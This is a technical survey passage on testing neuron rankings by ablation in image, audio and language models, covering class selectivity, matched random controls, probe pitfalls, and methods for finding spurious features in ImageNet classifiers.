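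A drop in a class's accuracy can mean either that the network has lost ability to recognize the class or that its decision threshold has shifted. The two-way test of Bau and colleagues separates these cases somewhat better, because a network that predicts "ski resort" less often also makes fewer false alarms, which partly offsets its misses. A more direct check is to compare how well the class's logit separates images of the class from other images before and after the removal.

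### Matched controls

A set of neurons can look important for a class even if removing any similar set would have the same effect. This is a particular risk with two classes. Any removal that pushes the answers towards "impaired" lowers accuracy on healthy speakers, so the removed neurons will look like "healthy" neurons whether or not they have anything to do with health. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared each selected set with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Matching by layer is necessary because the effect of a removal depends on depth. In all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested, removals in early layers did more damage than removals in later ones.

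If $x$ is the effect of the selected set, and $\bar y$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the effects of $K$ random sets, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{x-\bar y}{s\sqrt{1+1/K}}$$

The comparison tests whether the selected set would be unusual among random sets. It is made between sets rather than recordings because when Zhao and colleagues compared random sets with one another recording by recording, 75% to 95% of them differed significantly. Any two sets change a network's outputs in slightly different ways, and with enough recordings a test will detect the difference.

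The selected neurons tend to have particular activity patterns, and removing very active neurons might do more damage whatever they respond to. Comparison with random sets doesn't rule this out, so Zhao and colleagues drew 20 more control sets for the eight sets with the strongest effects. They drew these controls without using the class labels, matching the selected neurons in each layer on how often they were active and on their mean activation.

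Comparison with equally active sets was a much harder test than comparison with ordinary random sets. Removing one set of "impaired" neurons from MiniCPM-o-4.5 lowered the lead of "impaired" by 2.63. Removing equally active sets lowered it by 0.64 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.86, so some of them had sizeable effects too. Six of the eight selected sets passed. One of the two that failed was a set of "impaired" neurons in Qwen3-Omni-30B. Removing it lowered the lead by 0.83, while removing equally active sets raised the lead by 1.60 on average. This set would have seemed modestly successful if it had been compared only with ordinary random sets.

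Zhao and colleagues also removed the selected neurons while the models judged whether the speaker was male or female. Removing the four strongest sets did not change those answers, so it had not simply broken the models. In a classifier with hundreds of classes, accuracy on the other classes provides the same check without extra work.

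## Testing whether the ranking finds the neurons that matter

Activation and contribution scores take little compute, so researchers often use them to guess which neurons a class depends on. They can check the guess by removing neurons and seeing whether removing the top-ranked ones does the most damage. Researchers have disagreed about the results of these experiments since 2018, mainly over class selectivity.

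### Do classes need the neurons that respond to them?

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons one at a time and compared each neuron's selectivity for the class it responds to most strongly with how much its removal raised the network's test loss. That loss reflects errors on all classes together. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the neurons in the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated. In the four-neuron classifier from the first section, selectivity has a rank correlation of 0.95 with how much each removal shrinks cat's lead over dog, while the correlation for contribution is 0.63.

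The correlation was much lower in trained networks. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), it was 0.095, and many highly selective neurons had almost no effect when removed. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information did no better than selectivity.

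On CIFAR-10, the negative correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the correlation. Selectivity rose with depth in these networks while the damage from removals fell, so pooling produces a negative correlation even if the two are unrelated within every layer.

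Zhou and colleagues replied that damage averaged over all classes is the wrong measure. If removing one neuron lowers accuracy by half a point on every class, and removing another lowers it by 30 points on just one of 365 classes, the average makes the first neuron look six times as important. This fits their results on AlexNet, where the more selective a neuron was, the less its removal reduced overall accuracy, but the more it reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class.

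This second relationship is real but weak. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom also worked on the original study, put the correlation at about −0.22 in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. The correlation is negative because Zhou and colleagues record a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so it means that removing more selective neurons tends to reduce accuracy more.

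| Network | Measure of damage | Correlation with selectivity | Damage from more selective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, Morcos and colleagues | Rise in loss over all classes | 0.095 | About the same |
| CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues | Rise in loss over all classes | −0.428 | Less |
| AlexNet on places, Zhou and colleagues | Change in accuracy on the worst-affected class | −0.22 | Somewhat more |

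A correlation of 0.22 in either direction means that selectivity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the neurons' ranks. According to Barrett and colleagues, some highly selective neurons were critical for a class and many were unimportant. Noise probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is, because the largest drop across 365 classes is partly due to chance, and even a neuron that does nothing useful will have a worst-affected class.

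Averaging can't explain all of the disagreement, though. With only ten classes, as in CIFAR-10, a 30-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by three points, which is easy to detect. Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of network. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, while the AlexNet had none. When Zhou and colleagues added it, the largest drops in class accuracy shrank in every convolutional layer.

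Neither side's correlations directly test a class-wise ranking. They use one value for each neuron's selectivity and one for the damage caused by removing it, and the two values can concern different classes. A neuron might be most selective for "bedroom", while removing it might reduce accuracy most on "youth hostel". A direct test would compare every neuron's selectivity for a single class, such as "bedroom", with the loss of accuracy on that class when the neuron is removed.

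### Predicting which class a removal will hurt

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to that test. They trained five AlexNet networks to classify places, each from different random starting weights. They then trained a logistic regression on the neurons in the last convolutional layer of three of these networks to predict, from a neuron's selectivity for each class, which class its removal would hurt most. They tested the regression on the neurons in the same layer of the other two networks.

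The prediction was right for 38.1% of the neurons. Using the correlation between activations and class probabilities gave 38.3%, overlap with concept labels gave 38.7%, and averaging the three predictions gave 39.1%. The layer has 256 neurons, so the test covered 512. The best and worst single scores differ by only three correct answers, so this evidence gives no reason to prefer one of them.

Picking one of 365 classes at random would succeed 0.27% of the time, so 38% is impressive, though a fairer baseline would be to always guess the class that removals hurt most often, which would do better than 0.27%. The prediction was still wrong for more than six neurons in ten. Because the regression learned from known removal results, the experiment shows that activation scores contain information about which class a removal will hurt. It doesn't show that sorting neurons by their raw scores would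 recover that information.

In the rotation test, removing a neuron hurt one class more than removing a random mixture of neurons did. This is a reason to rank neurons instead of arbitrary directions, but it doesn't favour any particular score for ranking them. The advantage over random directions was also almost entirely class-specific. For overall accuracy, Zhou and colleagues had to magnify the scale of their graphs a thousand times to make the gap visible.

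### Do large weights identify important neurons?

One very simple score predicted both kinds of damage in Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet. It is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming weights:

$$\|w_j\|_1=\sum_i |w_{j,i}|$$

Barrett and colleagues describe this sum as one of the best signals for pruning, which means deleting neurons to make a network smaller. Morcos and colleagues found no correlation between the sum and selectivity in their ImageNet network, and a negative correlation on CIFAR-10.

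The L1 norm can't rank neurons separately for each class because it is the same for every class. At most, it can be used to choose which neurons to examine first. Like mean activation, it also depends on each neuron's arbitrary scale.

### Networks trained to be more or less selective

Removing a neuron shows what happens to a network that learned to work with that neuron present. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed that question by changing the training objective:

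$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the neurons in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

| ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet | Mean selectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
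| No change to training | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| Moderate penalty ($\alpha=-1$) | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| Stronger penalty ($\alpha=-3$) | 0.12 | Not significantly different from 51.6% |

Accuracy got clearly worse only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of two points of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest setting the ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of only about 25%.

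A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of activations with the highest selectivity. Even the best combination was less selective when the penalty was stronger, so the training had mostly removed selectivity rather than moving it. But in the last two convolutional layers, the best combination stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. Class-wise rankings usually come from these late layers, where the training may have spread class information over many neurons without removing it.

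These results show that a network can classify images well with hardly any selective neurons. But the penalty produces a different network, so an ordinary one may still rely on its selective neurons. Someone who wants to edit an existing classifier therefore has to run removal experiments on it.

### Selective neurons early and late in training

It is odd that networks develop so many selective neurons if they don't need them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* tracked ResNet-50 networks over 90 epochs (passes over ImageNet). Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four blocks of layers. It then fell within a few epochs in the first three blocks, but stayed high in the last.

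At each stage of training, the study removed growing numbers of neurons from one block, either most selective first or in random order. In the first three blocks, random order did more damage throughout training. Removing the most selective neurons first did more damage in these blocks in early epochs than in later ones, most clearly in the third block. In the last block, removing the most selective neurons first did more damage than random order throughout training.

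The study also applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the first three blocks. Networks penalized from the start ended up much less accurate, while those trained for one epoch before the penalty began did about as well as ordinary networks. Selective neurons in early and middle layers therefore seem to remain from a brief early phase of training in which the network depended on them. Rewarding selectivity in those early epochs did not help.

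The result for the last block is encouraging for rankings in late layers, but it seems to conflict with Morcos and colleagues, who found no relationship there. Redundancy may explain the difference. Morcos and colleagues removed one neuron at a time, so other neurons could compensate, while the later study removed whole sets. Leavitt and Morcos point out that Amjad and colleagues found a similar difference, in which selectivity appeared useless when neurons were removed singly but beneficial when they were removed cumulatively. All of these studies use selectivity for the class that activates each neuron most and measure overall performance, so they don't test the order of neurons within any one class's list.

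### How probes can hide a poor ranking

Researchers who work on language models often test a ranking without removing any neurons. They train a probe on only the top-ranked neurons and use its accuracy to measure the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov warned that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a good probe can extract the right answer from badly chosen neurons.

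Fan and colleagues show that the problem is serious. They trained linear probes to recognise parts of speech from BERT's neurons, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so guessing would score 50%. The table's last column gives each ranking's average overlap with the others, calculated as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Ranking | Probe accuracy with 30 neurons | With 100 neurons | Average overlap with other rankings |
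|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe weights | 95% | 98% | 0.18 |
| L1 probe weights | 93% | 96% | 0.24 |
| Probeless | 92% | 96% | 0.27 |
| Overlap with concept (IoU) | 91% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Random | 81% | 92% | 0.02 |

A probe trained on 100 random neurons is as accurate as one trained on the 30 neurons ranked highest by the probeless score. Each layer has 768 neurons, and many of them carry a little information about parts of speech, which the probe can combine. An accuracy of 92% therefore can't show that a ranking works unless it is compared with the accuracy of random neurons. This comparison is more informative with fewer neurons, since the L2 ranking beats random neurons by 14 percentage points with 30 neurons but by only 6 with 100.

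The L2 ranking comes first in the probe test, although it has fairly little in common with the other rankings. Part of its lead may come from the test itself, since the ranking and the test both use linear classifiers. Antverg and Belinkov found that this kind of similarity can inflate accuracy.

### Agreement as a substitute for ground truth

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons to check rankings against, so Fan and colleagues propose judging them by the consensus between methods. They assume that a neuron chosen by several methods is more likely to be informative. By this standard, the probeless score did best, and a method that models activations as bell curves did worst, with an average overlap of 0.09.

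The overlap of up to 66% mentioned earlier is for the closest pair of methods, and the averages are much lower. At an average overlap of 0.27, two lists of 30 neurons have about 13 in common. At 0.09 they have about five, and random lists have about one. The methods clearly detect something real, but a list from one method mostly differs from a list from another.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a vote can give the wrong result. Several nearly identical methods can outvote a better one, and a method that finds an entirely different set of useful neurons will score badly.

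### Activation scores against interventions in language models

Two studies from October 2026 directly compare activation scores with interventions. One of them, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), studies latents, the learned directions of sparse autoencoders, but its main argument also applies to neurons. If two neurons always have the same activation and the output depends only on the second, every score that uses just activations and outputs rates them equally, although removing the first does not change the output.

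They prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the network, its activations and outputs on ordinary inputs can't determine the effect of an intervention that produces combinations of activations outside the range those inputs cover. More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Gradients help because they come from the network itself and show how its output would respond to a small change in any direction.

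Guo and colleagues then switched off single latents in four language models while the models answered questions on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. They used two methods to predict whether this would raise or lower the probability of the answer. The first amounts to gradient times activation with the sign reversed. The second used a linear regression of the output on the latent's activation at the last token of the prompt.

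Predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, while predictions from the regression had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. The regression did worse than chance (50%) partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the four models, about a third of the latents selected by another activation-based method had a noticeable estimated effect but a predicted effect of about zero. Almost none of these latents were ever active at the last token, the only position the regression used. Scoring neurons at one position and removing them at every position will cause the same problem.

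After seeing the results, the researchers picked an example from Gemma-2-9B that shows how this affects a ranking. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 34.9%. Switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed that probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%.

Guo and colleagues also compared the scores by using each one to choose up to ten latents per task, then switching those latents off on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradients had a larger effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients for every combination of model and task, and a larger effect than those chosen by differences in class means in most cases. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and gradients have an advantage because they approximate the effect being tested.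 The consistent difference is still useful to know about, since the other scores take less compute.

The other study, by Kadir and colleagues, uses "neuron" in an unusual sense, to mean one dimension of an attention head's output. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. The researchers had five models copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They used removal experiments to find the heads that mattered, then ranked the neurons within those heads both by information gain and by how much removing each one lowered the probability of the right answer.

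The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, the top neurons differed but belonged to the same head, and in the last they belonged to different heads. The agreement on heads is weaker evidence than it seems, because in one of those three models only one head was left after the selection. But comparing only the top neurons is a strict test. If several neurons separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, tiny differences decide which one has the highest information gain. The overlap between the two top-20 lists would be a more informative measure.

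Kadir and colleagues also used the top neuron in the removal ranking to detect prompts that ask for network information. They measured its AUC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Model | Best neuron, original data | Best neuron, new source | Whole heads, new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
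| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

The original test data were new to the detectors but came from the same source as the training data. When the researchers switched to internet records from another institution and used trivia questions as the negative examples, three of the five single-neuron detectors did worse than chance. Detectors that used every dimension of the selected heads still performed well. The experiment tests what a neuron's activation indicates, so the models may still rely on these neurons when they copy the new records. But a neuron that performs perfectly on held-out data can still be a poor indicator on data from another source.

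### Class-specific neurons in an audio model

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (February 2026) selected neurons by their activations, then tested the selection by switching neurons off. Its audio model has 36,864 neurons, and a classifier on top assigns recordings to classes. The researchers switched off the 26 neurons they had found to be specific to both classical music and jazz, and compared the effect with that of switching off 26 random neurons.

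Removing randomly chosen neurons changed nothing. Removing the selected neurons raised accuracy on country and pop, perhaps because the classifier had been relying too much on those neurons. This shows that the neurons affect the classifier's decisions, but not that the classifier needs them to recognise classical music or jazz, which it had identified perfectly before the removal.

A second test gave a clearer result. The researchers switched off 22 neurons that counted as specific to both angry and happy speech. Accuracy on these two emotions fell, while accuracy on the others changed little. Switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This pattern would be expected from a successful class-wise selection. However, the selected neurons are probably more active than random ones, so a fairer comparison would use equally active controls, as Zhao and colleagues did.

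### A test protocol

A good test starts with a prediction that could turn out to be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, give examples of weak and strong predictions. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" is weak, because such neurons might exist without doing anything. A strong version predicts that removing neurons selective for a feature will lower accuracy on inputs with that feature, in proportion to their selectivity. It also predicts that if the network instead relies on combinations of neurons, removing a combination will do more damage than removing single neurons.

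To test a class-wise ranking, a researcher might predict that removing the top 20 neurons for "bedroom" will lower accuracy on bedrooms more than removing any of 20 matched random sets, and will lower accuracy on the other classes by less than one percentage point on average. The researcher should choose these numbers before running the test.

A held-out test ranks the neurons on one set of inputs and measures the damage from removing them on another. If the number of neurons to remove is also undecided, the test needs a third set for choosing it. Inputs from a different source make the test harder and more informative, as the results for the network-information detectors show.

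One test compares the top neurons with random sets of the same size from the same layer, preferably with similar activity. With 20 random sets, a worthless ranking still has a 1 in 21 chance of beating them all. If the rankings for all 1,000 classes were worthless, about 48 would pass. A paper that shows a few striking classes should therefore report how many classes it tested.

Removing neurons ranked as important to one class can also damage the others, so the test should record the change in accuracy for every class. The difference between the target class's drop in accuracy and the average drop across the other classes measures how specific the damage is to the target. Counting false alarms can also reveal whether the removal shifted the decision threshold.

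One way to test whether a ranking is stable across samples is to split the ranking data in half, rank the neurons on each half, and compare the lists. In a layer of 512 neurons, two random lists of 20 share 20 × 20 / 512 ≈ 0.8 neurons on average. Sharing 15 would indicate a stable ranking, while sharing three would mean that the order is mostly noise or that many neurons are nearly tied.

Stability across training runs can be tested by comparing how much damage ablating the top neurons does in each network, and how well a score predicts that damage. The lists of top neurons can't be compared directly, because neuron 17 in one network has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another network trained from different starting weights. Leavitt and Morcos used 20 networks per setting in their selectivity experiments for this reason. One network is enough for someone who only wants to explain or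 edit that network.

One way to test the ranking is to compare each neuron's selectivity, contribution and removal damage for the same class, and examine the neurons on which these scores disagree. High selectivity with no contribution suggests that the network doesn't use the neuron for that class. If a neuron has high contribution but removing it does no damage, it may contribute equally to rival classes, or other neurons may compensate for its removal.

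| What the test shows | Likely explanation | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| The damage disappears on new inputs | The ranking fitted chance patterns or quirks of one dataset | Rank on more varied inputs |
| Matched random sets do as much damage | The layer is sensitive to any removal of that size | Remove fewer neurons, or use another score |
| Other classes lose as much as the target | The classes share these neurons | Score the difference between two logits |
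| A probe works well, but removal does nothing | The information is present but unused, or backups exist | Remove the neurons together with others that carry the same information |
| Two halves of the data give different lists that do equal damage | Many neurons are interchangeable | Report the set and ignore the exact order |
| Two halves give different lists, and neither does much damage | There are too few inputs, or the class relies on many neurons | Add inputs, then remove larger sets |
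| The result appears in only one training run | It depends on how that network happened to develop | Limit the claim to that network |

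## Reading the ranking: naming the top neurons and finding shortcuts

A ranking that passes these tests might show that neuron 812 matters for "hummingbird", but not what the neuron responds to. People can look at the images that activate it most and name it themselves, or they can use software that proposes a name. Either way, the name is a hypothesis, and researchers differ a lot in how thoroughly they test it.

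### How Salient ImageNet labels neurons

Singla and Feizi used the top of each ranking to find shortcuts that nobody had thought to look for. They took their neurons from a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which means it was trained on images altered slightly to fool it. This training lowers accuracy but makes neurons easier to interpret. If someone alters an image to raise a neuron's activation, the changes usually look like noise when the network is ordinary, but people can recognise them when it is adversarially trained.

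The researchers chose 232 ImageNet classes on which several models were most or least accurate. For each class, they ranked the 2,048 neurons of the penultimate layer by weight times activation and kept the top five. For each of these neurons, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw the five images that activated it most among those the network assigned to the class. Heatmaps marked where in each image the neuron was active, and altered copies exaggerated whatever it responded to. The copies help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

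Five workers judged each pair of a class and a neuron. The neuron counted as core for that class if most workers thought the highlighted feature was part of the main object, and as spurious if most chose a separate object or the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five neurons were spurious. Neurons ranked fourth or fifth were spurious more often than those above them, so looking further down the lists would probably turn up more shortcuts.

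A label based on five images is only useful if the neuron responds to the same thing in many other images. For each spurious pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most, about 5% of the class's training images, and showed workers the top five and bottom five. For 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers agreed that the heatmaps highlighted the same feature in both sets.

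Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the labels to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 neuron-class pairs were spurious, spread across 357 classes. They also ran a harder check on both core and spurious pairs, using the top 260 images for each. The labels held for 96.5% of the core pairs and 86.8% of the spurious ones. One neuron, which seems to respond to mountains, was spurious for "Alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano", so the label describes how a neuron relates to a particular class.

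### Do classifiers rely on the spurious regions?

To find out whether other classifiers use the highlighted regions, Singla and Feizi added random noise to them. If $m$ is the heatmap, with values between 0 and 1, and $z$ is random noise, the altered image is

$$x+\sigma\,(z\odot m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. They avoided blacking out the regions because a classifier that has never seen black patches might fail for that reason alone. At the strength they mostly used, 0.25, people can still see everything in the picture.

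An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) in the data. Noise on any one of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any one of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. That count compares the most damaging spurious feature in each class with the least damaging core one, so it is better for finding suspicious classes than for estimating how often the model relies heavily on shortcuts.

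Singla and Feizi also tested four ordinary classifiers on all the classes together. Adding noise to core regions lowered accuracy about as much as adding it to spurious regions, and they concluded that the classifiers do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

That conclusion looks too strong now. Singla and colleagues found several flaws in the comparison. The two accuracies came from different images, the spurious heatmaps were less reliable than the core ones, and the two kinds of heatmap could overlap. In a revised test, they used the same images for both measurements, and put the noise either on an enlarged core region or on everything outside it. They summarised the result as relative core sensitivity:

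$$\text{RCS}=\frac{A_{\text{out}}-A_{\text{on}}}{2\min(\bar A,\,1-\bar A)}$$

Here $A_{\text{out}}$ is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $A_{\text{on}}$ is the accuracy with noise on the core region, and $\bar A$ is their average. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so a network doesn't get a low score just for being robust to noise. For example, accuracies of 52% and 12% give an RCS of 0.40 / 0.64, or about 0.62.

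Across 42 models from 2022 or earlier, the average score was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. Both averages are above zero, so these networks depend more on the object than on its surroundings, on average. Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The network that supplied the labelled neurons was adversarially trained, so it may rely on shortcuts slightly more than an ordinary one.

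The noise tests are about regions of images, and the heatmaps come from a different network's neurons. They can show that a classifier needs the water to recognise a drake, but they don't identify which of its own neurons respond to water.

### What the top five neurons miss

Some spurious features are harmless. Singla and colleagues point out that the flame of a burning match can hide the match, and then the flame is good evidence that there is a match. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, therefore look for harmful spurious features, which are enough to trigger a class on their own. In their main example, several ImageNet classifiers label a photograph of a hummingbird feeder "hummingbird" even though no bird is in it.

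The feeder does not appear among the five neurons that rank highest for "hummingbird" in Singla and Feizi's network. Those five neurons mostly show the same kind of image, which is a common problem. For "badger", three of the top five neurons have exactly the same five top images. For "groom", four of the five have nearly the same images, yet the workers labelled three of these neurons spurious and one core.

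Duplicates waste places on a short list, and averaging tends to keep rarer features off it. Neuhaus and colleagues found the feeder clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the hummingbird logit on those images and nothing on the rest, while five bird neurons each add 1 on every image. The feeder neuron's average contribution is only 0.6, so it ranks sixth and misses a top-five list, even though its effect on images with a visible feeder is four times that of any bird neuron.

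### Principal components of the contributions

Neuhaus and colleagues look for features that make some images of a class different from others. Their tool is principal component analysis, applied to each class separately. For class $c$, they collect the neurons' contributions on an image into a vector $u(x)$ with entries $u_j(x)=w_{c,j}\,a_j(x)$. The logit is the sum of these entries plus the bias. They compute the mean vector $\bar u$ over the training images of the class, and then the covariance matrix

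$$C=\sum_{x}\big(u(x)-\bar u\big)\big(u(x)-\bar u\big)^{\top}$$

The eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of this matrix are the principal components. They are at right angles to one another and have length 1, so every image's deviation from the mean is a sum of components:

$$u(x)-\bar u=\sum_l v_l\,\langle u(x)-\bar u,\;v_l\rangle$$

Adding up the entries on both sides turns this into a statement about the logit. If $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, so that $\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$, then

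$$z_c(x)=b_c+\langle\mathbf 1,\bar u\rangle+\sum_l\alpha_l(x),\qquad \alpha_l(x)=\langle\mathbf 1,v_l\rangle\,\langle u(x)-\bar u,\;v_l\rangle$$

The first two terms are the same for every image, and $\alpha_l(x)$ is what component $l$ adds to or subtracts from the logit on image $x$.

In the invented example, the five bird neurons have zero variance. The feeder neuron has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 4² = 2.04, so it alone forms the first component. It adds 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 to the logit on images with a feeder and subtracts 0.6 on the others. In a real network, a component usually mixes many neurons. Because the components are at right angles, they overlap less than single neurons do.

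The method has the opposite weakness to the average. It would miss a shortcut that contributed equally to every image of a class, because the constant terms would absorb that contribution. In practice, a shortcut's contribution usually varies between images, and the search found that the class "puck" depends on ice hockey players and the rink.

To choose components for people to inspect, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 with the most variance. For each, they altered a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible, then kept the ten components whose altered images the network most confidently assigned to the class. This step also needs an adversarially trained network. Starting from grey matters because altering a photograph of a hummingbird exaggerates what is already there. If a grey image turns into a feeder with no bird, the feeder alone is probably enough for the network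 to predict the hummingbird class.

A machine learning researcher went through all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and a second person checked every component the first had marked. They agreed on 322 harmful spurious features in 233 classes.

To confirm this, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs for ones that showed a feature without the class object. Their own network and three ordinary classifiers all labelled empty feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves "koala". They even labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The researchers chose photographs that fooled all four classifiers, so these examples show that the mistake happens but not how often. A small test without this filter gives some idea of the rate, as their network labelled six of ten photographs of feeders "hummingbird", eight of ten of canalside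 buildings "gondola" and seven of ten of US flags "flagpole".

### Which search finds more?

Singla and colleagues report 630 spurious features and Neuhaus and colleagues 322, but the two numbers count different things.

| | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected for each class | 5 neurons | 10 components |
| How they chose them | Highest average contribution | High variance, then highest confidence on the altered grey image |
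| Who judged | Five crowd workers, by majority | Two people, who had to agree |
| Standard for "spurious" | The feature lies outside the main object | The feature also dominates an image made from scratch |
| Found | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

The networks also differed, so Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components in Singla and Feizi's network and compared them with its top five neurons. They counted how often two neurons, or two components, of one class had an identical top image. The worst class had 28 such pairs for neurons and 10 for components. The components also showed shortcuts that did not appear among the neurons, such as hands for "king snake" and trees for "groom".

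Neuhaus and colleagues say their method finds more spurious features on this network, even by the looser standard. The examples support this claim, and the count of duplicates makes it plausible. A total over all 1,000 classes, with the same people judging both lists, would be stronger evidence.

Components no longer correspond to particular neurons. We can still subtract a component's effect from the logit, which is the idea behind an edit called SpuFix, but we can't look up "the feeder neuron" and delete it. For a neuron ranking, a simpler remedy would be to skip any neuron whose top images repeat those of a higher-ranked one, and to rank by variance as well as by mean.

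### Naming neurons by logical deduction

Naming neurons by hand is slow because people have to look at thousands of images, and they may disagree about what they see. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) instead names neurons with a program that reasons over a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods for Hidden Neuron Activation Analysis* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) develops the method further and applies it to the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene.

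For each neuron, the positive set $P$ contains the images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative set $N$ contains those that reach at most 20%. Every image comes with a list of the objects in it. The program looks for a category, or a combination such as "mountain and bushes", that fits the positive images and not the negative ones. It scores a candidate $E$ by

$$\text{coverage}(E)=\frac{|\{p\in P: E\text{ fits }p\}|+|\{n\in N: E\text{ does not fit }n\}|}{|P|+|N|}$$

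High coverage is easy to reach when negative images far outnumber positive ones. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, a label that fits no image would score 0.90, so the second stage matters more. Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the new images activated the neuron. They used further images to test whether the neuron was significantly more active on images for its label than on images for the other labels.

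They compared the method with two others. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to pick names from a list of 20,000 common words. For the other method, they gave the object lists to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, and asked it what set the positive images apart.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that also passed the significance test | Distinct labels among them |
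|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |

Concept induction gave the most varied labels, but GPT-4 named more neurons, and newer language models would probably do better still. Each method found confirmed labels for fewer than half of the 64 neurons.

### How often a label misleads

A confirmed label can still be a poor guide to what a neuron has detected. Neuron 1 in this network is labelled "cross walk", and 89% of the new pictures of crosswalks activated it, but so did 29% of the pictures retrieved for other labels. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures such false alarms at several activation thresholds and also tests requiring several neurons with related labels to be active together.

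| Neurons that must be active | Skyscraper images that activate them | Other images that activate them | Other images, above 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% | 5.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

Three neurons together have about half the false alarms of neuron 22 alone and miss few skyscrapers. Adding a fourth costs much more.

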